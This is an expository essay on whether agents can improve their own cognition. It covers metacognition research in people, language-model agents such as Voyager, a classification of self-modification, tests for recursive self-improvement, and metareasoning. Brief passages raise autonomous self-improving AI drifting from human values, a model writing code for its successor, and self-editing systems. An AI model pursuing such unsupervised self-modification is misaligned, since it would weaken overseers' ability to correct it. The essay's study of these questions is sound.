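# Metacognitive learning and recursive self-improvement: can an agent learn to improve its own cognition?

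## Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking or learning. People use it when they sense that a forgotten name will soon come back to them, or when they stop studying because they judge that they know enough for an exam. Recursive self-improvement is a lasting change a system makes to itself that also makes it better at producing later improvements. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether an agent can learn to improve its own cognition. An agent that observes its own reasoning might find out where it tends to go wrong and reason better from then on. It might also find out which ways of learning work for it and become a better learner.

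An agent that answers mathematics problems can give an answer at once, or it can write out a solution step by step and check the result. Writing out the steps is wasted effort for 7 × 8, but an immediate answer is risky when the problem is to count the ways to seat nine people at a round table so that two of them stay apart. To choose well, the agent needs to know how often it gets this kind of problem right by each method, which no problem statement contains. It could learn this by keeping notes on which method succeeded, provided that it can tell a success from a failure when it writes them.

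### The two-level model

Researchers ran experiments on metacognition before the word existed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Josef Hart showed in 1965 that people can judge with some reliability whether they will later remember something they can't recall at the moment. The child psychologist John Flavell coined "metacognition" in the following decade, modeling it on "metalanguage", a language for describing a language. His 1979 account emphasizes what a person knows about attention, memory, problem-solving and other cognitive matters.

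*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) proposes a mechanism with two levels of thinking: an object level, which works on the task, and a meta level, which observes and directs that work. Monitoring carries information up from the object level, and control carries instructions down to it. The paper compares this arrangement to a telephone handset. Control is like speaking into the handset, and it lets the meta level start an activity, continue it, stop it or replace it with another. Monitoring is like listening, and the meta level needs it as a separate channel because speaking alone gives no information about the other end of the line.

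The meta level holds a model of the object level's current state. Monitoring updates the model with information from the object level, and control relies on the model. The object level has no corresponding model of the meta level, and this asymmetry distinguishes the two. Nelson and Narens give two contrasting cases. A spy who gathers information about a system but cannot influence it monitors without controlling. Two department chairs who tell each other about their departments are on an equal footing, so neither is the meta level of the other.

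In the mathematics agent, the object level produces the solutions. The meta level picks a method, checks the result, and either accepts it or starts another attempt. The notes record how the object level has performed and are part of the meta level's model of it. One program can fill both roles at different moments, since the direction of information flow defines the levels. Nelson and Narens mention that the scheme extends to more than two levels, though they needed only two. An agent that improves its way of improving has a use for further levels, because it also monitors the process that chose and revised its methods.

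Psychologists disagree about how much self-understanding metacognition requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one camp, the monists, who count uncertainty as metacognitive only if the creature judges that it is uncertain. Dualists hold that a bare feeling of ease or doubt can be enough. Their view is supported by experiments in which 20-month-olds turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, well before they can talk about what they know. Monists answer that simple learning from reward could produce this kind of behaviour. An engineer can leave the dispute open, because a signal that rises when an answer is likely to be right can guide the choice of method whether or not the agent has beliefs about its own mind.

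### A student who stops studying

*Self-Regulated Learning* (Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell, 2013) reviews research on how people manage their own study. It describes students who work on chapter 3 until they judge that they will remember it in the test, and then move on to chapter 4. The judgement is monitoring, and moving on is control.

Nelson and Narens break the decision into steps. Before she starts, the student sets a "norm of study", which is the degree of mastery she will need on the day of the test plus an allowance for what she expects to forget before then. After a stretch of work she makes a judgement of learning, which is a prediction of how she would do on the test. If the judgement has reached the norm, she stops. Otherwise, she gives the material more time, picks a strategy, applies it and judges again. The strategies come from a mental library, which holds an estimate of how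 fast she will learn each kind of material with each strategy. Recitation might rank high for vocabulary and low for proofs. The mathematics agent's notes have the same form, with a success rate for each method on each kind of problem.

The procedure is sensible, but every step depends on the judgement. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test. They then recalled 49% of the items. Their control may have worked properly, since they stopped when they felt sure, as instructed, but that feeling was often mistaken. The experiment allowed only one stretch of study per item, and people routinely master material over several rounds, so the figure doesn't show how well people learn in general. It does show that a reasonable stopping rule can fail badly when the judgement it relies on is wrong.

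Part of the trouble may be that a student who judges her learning just after reading an item still holds it in short-term memory. Being able to recall it then is good evidence that she can recall it a few seconds later, but much weaker evidence that she will recall it in the exam. In preliminary results from Nelson and Narens, people predicted their later recall more accurately if they waited a little before judging.

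Early researchers assumed that people measure the strength of a memory directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. Bjork and colleagues argue that people's errors better fit a speedometer, which infers a car's speed from how fast its wheels turn. Learners infer the state of their memory from cues, such as how familiar a page looks or how quickly an answer comes to mind, and these cues can change for reasons unrelated to learning. A student who skims a chapter to see what she still has to study will tend to overrate her knowledge because the answers are in front of her. Learners can also fail to account for forgetting. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* reports the argument that people stop studying once they can answer correctly because they don't foresee that they will forget.

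People's judgements of their own memory can be consistent without being accurate. In their first experiment, in 1976, Nelson and Narens showed people number-word pairs once, then had them compare the pairs two at a time and say which they felt they knew better. Someone who put A above B and B above C would very probably put A above C, and the judgements held up on a retest. But they barely predicted which pairs the person would later recognise. Nelson and Narens came to compare their subjects' view of their own memories to a fun-house mirror, which shows the same distorted image every time. They eventually concluded that the pairs had never entered long-term memory well enough for anyone to monitor them.

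Misjudging a learning method can do more lasting damage than misjudging how well one knows a chapter, because the error could misdirect every later choice between methods. Bjork and colleagues cite experiments by Kornell in which students learned some material by massed practice (repetitions close together) and some by spaced practice (repetitions spread out). Ninety per cent of the students did better with spacing, but after trying both, 72% said that massing had been more effective. The review suggests that massed practice feels easier and that people mistake this ease for learning. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if its notes recorded how convincing its answers looked instead of how often they were right.

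Control can also fail by itself. Kornell and Bjork (2008) observe that errors in either monitoring or control can lead to poor study decisions. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* gives the example of a person who readily says she has not learned 40 of 60 items but may still be reluctant to restudy all 40, either to save effort or because she underestimates how much another round would help. Stopping early to save effort is sometimes the right choice, though, because thinking takes time and energy.

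There is good reason to believe that metacognitive judgements steer behaviour and do not merely accompany it. Metcalfe (2009), in *Metacognitive Judgments and Control of Study*, argued this from the evidence then available. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, found that merely asking for a judgement can change the decision that follows. In their first experiment, 33 participants studied 64 pairs of unrelated words and said after each whether they wanted to see it again. For half of the pairs, they also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to remember the pair. They asked to restudy 48% of the pairs they had rated and 40% of the others. The effect also appeared with general-knowledge questions and related word pairs.

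The rating made people more cautious, but the first experiment gave no sign that it made them more discerning. Their choices were about equally good at identifying the pairs they would later fail to recall, with or without the rating. They also recalled slightly fewer of the rated pairs. Because nobody restudied any pairs, the experiment doesn't show whether the extra caution would have helped.

### The parts of a language-model agent

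Much current work on self-improving agents starts from a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The output depends on the model's weights, numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. A large model has billions of them. The output also depends on the prompt, which is the input text. A prompt can include a question, instructions, examples or notes from earlier work, and it affects the output only while it remains in the input.

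A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. The model generates each new piece of text from the text so far, so the written steps can lead it to an answer it would have missed if it had replied immediately. The mathematics agent's two methods differ in whether the model writes these steps or answers immediately. The steps read like a report of how the model reached its answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the report is faithful.

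A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that turn it into an agent. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the usual parts: standing instructions loaded at the start of each task, a working memory of what has happened so far, and optionally a long-term store and a set of tools, such as a program that runs Python code. In the mathematics agent, the scaffold would pass the problem to the model, run the check, save the notes and put the relevant ones into the next prompt. An agent can therefore change in its weights or in its scaffold, and the difference matters when deciding what counts as self-improvement.

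In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. For the mathematics agent, the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. This works as long as someone has the correct answers. If the reward has to come from the agent's own assessment of its work, a monitoring error can affect later decisions too, because training builds it into the weights.

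Liu and van der Schaar apply the two-level model to such agents by placing learning at the lower level. They define metacognitive learning as a process in which a meta level uses knowledge of the agent's abilities, the goals and the available learning strategies to plan what to learn and how, then evaluates progress and revises the plan. Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but lacks agility, plans her drills accordingly, tracks how many passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practice alone stops helping. The definition applies whether the agent does the planning or its human designers have fixed the plan in advance.

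Whether an agent can learn to improve its own cognition depends on three things. The first is whether it knows its own reasoning. The mathematics agent would have to recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong and accurately describe how it reached its answers. The second is whether it can use that knowledge to improve. A note such as "weak at counting problems" is useful only if it leads to more correct answers on problems the agent has not met before. The third is whether the improved agent is better at improving itself. If the agent used to solve six counting problems in ten and now solves eight, it has become better at mathematics but may be no better at spotting its mistakes or deciding what to practise next.

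## What counts as improving one's own cognition

If the mathematics agent adds "weak at counting problems" to its notes, it has changed something about itself, but whether it has improved its cognition depends on the note's effect. The note could lead the agent to write out more steps or practise differently, or it could change nothing about how the agent works.

### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

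Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, classifies such changes by separating three parts of a system. Rules constrain what the system does, mechanisms change the rules, and criteria are used to select or judge the changes. In a neural network, the weights act as rules, although nobody wrote them as rules. The mechanism is the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, and the criterion is the loss function, which scores the network's errors. For the mathematics agent, the rules include its ways of solving a counting problem, the code that turns its results into revised notes is a mechanism, and the criterion is the share of correct answers.

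Engineers also need to distinguish two parts of a system, the improver and the evaluator. The improver proposes and makes changes to the system, and is roughly what Koch means by a mechanism. The evaluator selects which changes to keep, and it can misapply the criterion, for instance by favouring convincing answers over correct ones.

Koch writes a change as R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W), where the mechanism M produces the new rule from the old rule R(t), given the criterion N and the state of the world W. Answering a question changes what the agent holds in working memory, but it doesn't change the rule if the agent would handle the same question the same way tomorrow. Koch distinguishes four regimes by the deepest part a change reaches.

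| Regime | What changes | Example in a person | Example in the mathematics agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No rule, mechanism or criterion | Pulling a hand away from something hot | Answers a question and keeps nothing from it |
| Local | A low-level rule | Coming to expect food after a tone | Stores a formula for round-table seatings |
| Structural | A control rule, or a mechanism that changes rules | Switching from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by shape | Rewrites the procedure that revises its notes |
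| Evaluative | The criterion for judging changes | Coming to want different things from life | Starts to prefer short solutions to correct ones |

The distinction between local and structural change matters most for self-improvement, and the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning illustrates it. Suppose a dog hears a tone before each meal, and V is how strongly it expects food when it hears the tone. Each meal moves V toward λ, the strongest expectation the food can support, by ΔV = αβ(λ − V), where α and β set the speed of learning. Koch treats V as a local rule and the equation as the mechanism that updates it. Anything the dog learns about the tone is a local change as long as the equation stays the same. If experience altered the equation so that the dog learned faster about every new signal, the change would be structural.

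Koch finds no uncontroversial artificial example of the evaluative regime. Designers generally set the criterion, and a system that revised its own criterion would still need a standard for judging the revision.

### Self-descriptions that cause changes

Koch treats the depth of a change as independent of the role self-representation plays in it, so a deep change doesn't require self-understanding. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, and the network doesn't need to represent those weights. Koch calls such a change blind. Conversely, a person with a complete map of the connections in her brain would still have no means of adjusting a particular synapse. A change is reflexive when the system's representation of what it is changing helps to cause the change. For example, a student makes a reflexive change when she notices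 that she only rereads her chapters and therefore starts testing herself.

Computer scientists had worked on this requirement in the 1980s under the name computational reflection. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, argued that a program that reasons about itself needs an account of itself that is causally connected to the running program in both directions. He gave the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what she did wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized, because a general description of herself would be useless. Her conclusions must then change how she paddles. Smith designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, in which a program could obtain a description of its own computation partway through and act on it.

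Three years later, Maes's *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* illustrated the two-way connection with a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the program's record of its position changes, and if the program changes the record, the arm moves. A reflective system is connected in the same way to its description of itself. In most of the languages that Maes surveyed, that description was the code running the program. The program could inspect and change this code, so the description could not be out of date. Designers could instead give the system a separate set of statements about itself, which might be easier to reason with. The system would then have to keep the statements and its behaviour in agreement, and Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build such a system.

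The notes of a language-model agent resemble Maes's separate statements. A note such as "weak at counting problems" may have been true when the agent wrote it and false after the next round of training, and it may not affect the model's behavior in either case. Engineers can read and alter every weight in such a model, but Koch points out that this does not give the model access to itself. To show that a note matters, an experimenter would have to remove or alter it and see whether the agent's later changes differ.

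### Who directs the learning

Liu and van der Schaar define metacognitive learning as having three components: knowledge, planning and evaluation. Evaluation includes judging whether the way of learning is working, for instance by comparing the benefit of saved notes with that of further training.

They call the learning intrinsic to the extent that the agent itself performs these functions, and extrinsic to the extent that people or a fixed program do. STaR trains a model on its own solutions that reach the correct answer. By this definition it is largely extrinsic, because its designers chose the problems, the training method and the measure of success.

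*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a more intrinsic case. It describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools without a set goal. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task based on the agent's possessions, its surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, and revises it using any error messages and feedback from the game. If a second instance of GPT-4 judges the task complete, the agent adds the program to a library of skills that later programs can use, but GPT-4's weights never change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent asks for another task.

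Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. When they chose its tasks at random instead, it found 93% fewer. A hand-designed sequence of tasks also did worse than Voyager's own choices, which Liu and van der Schaar take as a sign that agent-directed learning is beneficial. But the hand-designed sequence ignored the agent's current situation, so the advantage may have come from adapting tasks to that situation, regardless of whether the agent chose them. A better comparison would use a fixed algorithm that chose tasks from the same information GPT-4 received when choosing Voyager's.

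In Koch's terms, Voyager makes local changes by adding skills, and a description of its own record helps cause these changes. Its procedure for acquiring skills stays as its designers wrote it. Voyager cannot discover that four attempts are too few, or that it should learn some skills differently.

Liu and van der Schaar's other case is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character keeps a record of what it observes, and the model rates every entry for importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the character reflects, which happens two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 entries and proposes three questions about them. It then retrieves relevant memories and stores the conclusions it draws from them with the other memories.

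One character, a student called Klaus, has to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he picks Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passes but hardly knows, but with reflection he picks Maria, because the stored conclusions include his passion for research and her interest in it.

Liu and van der Schaar class this as metacognitive because the conclusions shape the character's long-term behaviour, but it is weak evidence about self-improvement. Park and colleagues wanted believable characters and tested for that, and Klaus's conclusion is about what he likes, not how he learns. The designers also fixed the threshold and the wording of the prompts.

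Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents need intrinsic control over how they learn to keep improving across many kinds of task. A fixed learning procedure relies on its designers' assumptions about the task and the learner. Training on solutions with correct answers suits mathematics but may be of little use for learning fine motor skills. A procedure can also stop working as the agent improves, for instance when it starts solving problems whose solutions it cannot reliably check.

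They acknowledge that their observations are preliminary and that only systematic studies could establish the relative strengths of intrinsic and extrinsic learning. Their most ambitious claim has the least evidence, since by their own account few if any agents revise how they learn. They warn that a fully autonomous agent could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, so they suggest that people and agents share the work, perhaps with people handing over more of it as the agent proves trustworthy.

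One might object that no agent's metacognition is intrinsic, because a human programmed it to reflect. Liu and van der Schaar reply that people set up every agent, and that what matters is who makes the decisions that shape learning as it happens. A teacher can tell a student to plan her revision and still leave the planning to her. The reply is reasonable, but it makes intrinsic control a matter of degree. Voyager's designers instructed GPT-4 to avoid tasks that were too hard, so they had some influence on every task it chose. The reply also depends on being able to distinguish the agent from its surroundings.

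### Where the system ends

Suppose the mathematics agent gets a seating problem wrong, notices the error and tries again. The second answer may be better, but the agent's weights, notes and procedures are the same as before, so this belongs to the fixed regime. If the agent saves a note that helps it with a similar problem next week, it has made a local change. The timescale also matters, because an instruction that stays in the prompt for an afternoon works like a rule until the session ends, and then has no effect.

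A model that engineers train on its own solutions is harder to classify. Its weights change permanently, but the change is made by the optimiser, which is not part of the model. Koch says that the model, considered alone, has been modified from outside. If the system includes the optimiser and runs it, the same event can count as local self-modification. Both descriptions are correct, but switching between them gives the model no new power over itself. Koch therefore requires anyone who claims self-modification to state the system's boundary and keep it the same across examples.

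An agent that edits its own prompt has a stronger claim to improving its own cognition, because the prompt is part of its scaffold. The depth of the change depends on what the agent writes. If it adds a note that rotating everyone around a table doesn't produce a new seating, it changes how it solves one kind of problem. If it adds a note to look for its most frequent type of error before choosing what to practise, it changes how it directs its learning, which is a structural change.

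The agent might also edit the procedure that edits its prompt. Suppose this procedure reads the last ten mistakes and immediately rewrites the prompt. The agent could change it to group the mistakes by cause and test each new prompt on fresh problems before adopting it. This would be structural self-modification if the procedure lies inside the boundary, but it isn't necessarily an improvement. Koch warns that a bad change to a mechanism can impair the system's ability to detect and correct later errors, whereas a bad change to a local rule may damage only one skill.

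The boundary is most contentious when a company's model writes code for its successor. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" is in such cases. He cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. The model alone does not improve itself here, because its code helps produce another model. The company, with its staff, models and computers, may well be improving how it makes models. But the share of code does not show who chose the experiments, who judged the results or whether the code sped up the work that was limiting progress.

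*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts the wider boundary, arguing that recursive improvement can run through people, AI agents and automated tests together. It traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design better ones. The paper reserves "autonomous" for a process in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with little human direction, and it requires descriptions of such a process to specify where people are involved.

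### A test for recursion

Repetition alone does not make improvement recursive. An agent could add a useful formula to its notes every day for a year without improving the procedure it uses to add them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise hold that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as an expansion of a system's capacity to improve. The criterion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is a retained change that alters how the system produces its next improvement. This criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because the alteration could be for the worse.

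A stricter test measures whether the changed system is better at making improvements than its earlier version. Suppose the mathematics agent has rewritten the procedure that revises its prompt. An experimenter takes two identical copies of an agent that solves 60% of counting problems, then applies the old procedure to one and the new procedure to the other. Both procedures get the same record of mistakes, the same tools and the same amount of compute. If the old procedure raises its copy to 70% and the new one raises its copy to 80%, and the difference holds over repeated runs, the new procedure is better at improving the agent under those conditions.

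*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls this a same-start comparison. The common starting point matters because an agent can look like a better improver for other reasons. For example, going from eight problems solved in ten to nine may be harder or easier than going from six to seven. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, warns that a successor may also score higher because of accumulated experience.

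Voyager shows that it can be hard to distinguish gaining experience from becoming better at improving oneself. Wang and colleagues put it in a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. With its library of skills, it needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. A version without the library needed 26 to 36 and failed one of its three attempts at a diamond pickaxe. The stored skills made later tasks easier, and in ordinary play Voyager also built new skills from them. But both versions acquired skills by the same procedure. Whether Voyager became better at improving itself, in a limited way, depends on whether the library counts as part of the improver. If it counts as experience instead, the experimenter should give it to both versions, and the difference would disappear.

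Another common experiment runs the whole improvement process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. Two self-editing systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, were tested this way. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, this experiment tests whether adaptation is valuable, not whether the improver improved. An improver that keeps adjusting to the agent it is working on could outperform the fixed one, yet its final version might do no better than the original if both started afresh.

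Even a same-start comparison holds only for the conditions of the experiment. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives the example of STOP, a program that rewrote its own procedure for improving programs. The new procedure helped when it used GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Koch suggests testing a changed system on several tasks, because a change to how it learns should affect its learning on many of them, while a local change should mainly affect what it has learned. The mathematics agent's new procedure would be stronger evidence of a change in how it learns if it also helped with algebra.

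Passing once shows that one change produced a better improver, but that improver might be unable to produce an even better one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore looks for successive gains over several generations, all measured by the same evaluator. Each system must help produce its successor, and the successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources.

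*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a same-start comparison between the original, human-written version of a research agent called AIDE and a new version produced by a 50-step run of self-improvement. Each version tried to improve the same agent for another 50 steps, in each of three runs. The results varied too much between runs to show which was the better improver, though the new version was not obviously worse.

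## Deciding how, and how long, to think

Checking an answer takes the mathematics agent time and computation, so it should check only when it expects the benefit to outweigh them. Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform, and when to stop, given that thinking uses resources. *Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) sets out a theory of it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the basic idea to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a chess program could use it to choose which lines of play to examine.

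### The value of a computation

In its simplest form, the value of a computation is the expected value of the action the agent would choose after it, minus the expected value of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of the computation. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, so an answer's expected value is its chance of being right. If a check costs 0.10 and raises that chance from 0.60 to 0.90, its value is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the agent should check. On an easier problem, the same check might raise the chance only from 0.95 to 0.97. Its value would then be 0.97 − 0.95 − 0.10 = −0.08, and the agent should answer without checking.

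A computation is valuable in this sense only if it might change what the agent does. If the agent would give the same answer whatever the result of the check, the check is worth −0.10, even if it makes the agent much more confident.

### Why looking one step ahead stops thought too early

The simple definition treats each computation as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption and show that it does not hold in general.

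Suppose the mathematics agent has a familiar method for counting problems that succeeds 70% of the time, and a new method it knows nothing about, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the new one. Before answering one important problem, it can try the new method on practice problems, but each trial lowers its utility by 0.001. A success would raise its estimate of the new method's success rate from 50% to about 67%, and a failure would lower it to about 33%. Both are below 70%, so neither result would make it switch methods. A single trial therefore has a net value of −0.001, and an agent that looks only one step ahead makes no trials.

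Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4. The chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and switching would then gain 0.05, so the expected gain is about 0.017. The expected loss from running the trials is only 0.0015, because the agent can stop if the first one fails. If the agent expects to use the method on a hundred later problems, the expected gain is a hundred times larger, while the loss from the trials stays the same.

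Hay and colleagues avoid the mistake by evaluating a whole course of thought together. In their meta-level decision process, the state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state, the agent either performs another computation at cost c or stops and takes the action that looks best. A policy is a rule that picks one of these for every state, and its value is the expected value of

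max μᵢ − cN,

where μᵢ is the expected utility of action i given the results at the moment of stopping, and N is the number of computations performed. The best policy makes the first practice trial because the trial could lead to a useful second one.

They prove that whenever the one-step agent would go on thinking, the best policy would too, so the one-step agent can stop too soon but never too late. They also prove limits on how long thinking can be worthwhile. In the example of the two methods, where p is the familiar method's success rate, the best policy makes at most p(1 − p)/c − 3 = 207 trials.

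Some problems have no such limit. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and the agent knows that the new one succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the two rates are again equally likely, so if a trial was worthwhile at the start, another is worthwhile now, however many the agent has already run. The probability of a long run like this falls exponentially with its length, and the best policy eventually stops with probability 1. Still, an agent following that policy can put more effort into a decision than the decision was worth.

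Finding the best policy can itself take a lot of computation, so Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one action at a time, which is enough to show the value of the second practice trial. They tested it on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, counting both a penalty for sampling and the loss from choosing a worse option. The blinkered policy had a lower total loss than the rival policies. The one-step policy stopped sampling once no single sample could change its choice, which happened early.

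The blinkered policy assumes that a computation about one action reveals nothing about the others. This may be false for the mathematics agent, since it would reconsider every method if it discovered that it had misread a question. The theory also requires estimates of what a computation is likely to reveal, and *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) notes that these may be hard to get. But crude estimates can still be useful. Russell and Wefald wrote a program for the board game Othello that used the single-step assumption, and the program soundly beat a conventional search program while examining far fewer positions.

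### The cost of deciding how to think

Estimating the value of a check also takes computation. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese ask how an agent should divide its limited resources between metareasoning and solving the problem.

The two checks above show how the division can go wrong. Suppose half of the agent's problems are hard and half are easy, and a check raises its chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.90 on a hard problem and from 0.95 to 0.97 on an easy one. The table gives the agent's chance of a right answer minus the total penalty for thinking.

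| Policy | Hard problem | Easy problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| Always check | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.835 |
| Check only hard problems, at no cost for telling them apart | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Check only hard problems, after spending 0.05 to tell them apart | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 |

Choosing perfectly which problems to check improves on checking all of them by 0.04 per problem. So an agent that loses 0.05 per problem by deciding whether to check does worse than one that checks everything, even if it always decides correctly.

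An agent could first estimate whether a decision deserves any thought, but making that estimate also takes computation, as does deciding whether to make it. The regress has no natural end if the agent must justify each piece of thinking by further thinking. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that perfect rationality is the wrong foundation for artificial intelligence because no real system can meet its requirements. They propose bounded optimality instead, where the goal is to find the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment. Such a program need not work out why its way of thinking is a good one.

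### Learned policies

A learned policy cuts the regress short. The mathematics agent could keep a rule such as "check counting problems and answer multiplications at once", apply it with almost no thought, and revise it after seeing how its answers turn out. The agent then works out most of what it needs during learning, instead of deliberating afresh about how to think on each problem. The update procedure runs automatically, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether each update is worthwhile.

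The rule will sometimes be wrong, because it relies on features that are quick to recognise. A counting problem may be easy because the agent has solved it many times, and a multiplication may be hard because its factors have nine digits. In the table's example, leaving a hard problem unchecked loses 0.20, and checking an easy one loses 0.08. If the rule makes both errors equally often, it still beats always checking as long as it missorts fewer than about 28% of problems. A quick rule that makes some mistakes can therefore be better than a slow one that makes none.

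A rule that gives each option a fixed score for how much it deserves thought can also fail, because the score should depend on the other options. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. One is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of either uncertain option, but doing so reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should investigate the −1.5 or 1.5 gamble first. If the known option is worth 1, it should start with the other gamble, because it can take the known option if that gamble turns out to be worth 0.25. Fixed scores would rank the two gambles the same way in both cases, so they would lead the agent to the wrong choice in at least one.

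Hay and colleagues tested a rule for when to stop thinking in the board game Go that takes little computation. The Go program they modified chose its moves by simulating many continuations. It selected the simulations with a method designed for gambling on slot machines, where each trial of a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad-looking move uses only computer time, so the method explored such moves too little. It also had no principle for deciding when to stop.

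Their version calculated an upper bound on how much further simulation could improve the choice of move. When the bound fell below a fixed threshold, the program stopped and saved its unused simulations for later turns. The researchers chose the threshold by trying several. With a favourable threshold and budget (10,000 simulations allotted to each turn), the modified program won 64% of its games against the original on a small 9 × 9 board. Early stopping led to poor moves when the budget was much smaller, and the saved simulations made little difference when it was much larger.

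### How people learn to plan

People have to decide how much to think, and they might learn to do so by trial and error. In metacognitive reinforcement learning, rewards strengthen a way of deciding as well as a particular action. *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback* (Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) models how people might learn how many moves to plan ahead. Earlier models by Lieder and Griffiths treated choosing a mental strategy as a one-off decision, but this model covers sequences of such choices, whose rewards might come later.

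The simulated learner chooses a planning horizon h, the number of moves it looks ahead. Its reward is the plan's payoff minus a penalty for planning, λ × bʰ × h, where b is the number of options at each move and λ is the penalty for one planning step. With two options per move, looking one move ahead takes 2 steps and looking four ahead takes 64. The learner predicts the payoff of each horizon from a few features, such as the number of moves it would leave unplanned, and corrects its predictions after carrying out each plan.

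In the first experiment, 304 adults planned routes between six cities, where each flight earned or lost a displayed sum of money. After three practice problems, they planned ten routes of four flights. For one group, planning the whole route made money, while planning less far ahead lost it. For the other group, the experimenters raised or lowered the value of every flight in a problem by the same amount, so that people made money on half of the problems and lost money on the rest, however far ahead they planned. This left the best route unchanged but made earnings a poor guide to how well people had planned.

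Participants with informative rewards improved over the ten problems, while the other group showed no statistically significant improvement. With four flights left, participants with informative rewards planned 2.96 moves ahead on average, compared with 2.65 in the other group. These results fit the model's prediction, but a significant trend in one group but not the other does not by itself show that the groups learned at different rates.

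The second experiment tested whether feedback on planning could make up for uninformative rewards. Another 324 adults solved 16 training problems and then four test problems. After each training problem, half of them learned how far ahead they seemed to have planned and had to wait if they had planned too little. On a three-flight problem, they waited 7 seconds if they had planned two moves ahead and 21 seconds if they had planned one. The control group received no feedback and waited 8 seconds every time.

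The feedback group performed better across all the three-flight problems, but its advantage on the final four, after feedback had ended, was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). This p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it matches a one-sided test and appears to treat each person's four answers as independent observations. The final problems came from the same game, so even a clearer result would have shown only that the lesson lasted for a few minutes, not that people planned better elsewhere.

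In both experiments, researchers had to infer planning from the routes people chose. Later studies used a task that shows more of the planning. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), participants plan a spider's route through a maze and pay a fee for each click that uncovers the value of a location. Their score is the route's earnings minus the click fees, much as in the meta-level decision process. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* describes how to infer from the sequence of clicks which strategy a person followed on each trial, so researchers can see when the strategy changes. The fee is a measurable substitute for the mental effort of planning, but paying it may not feel like that effort.

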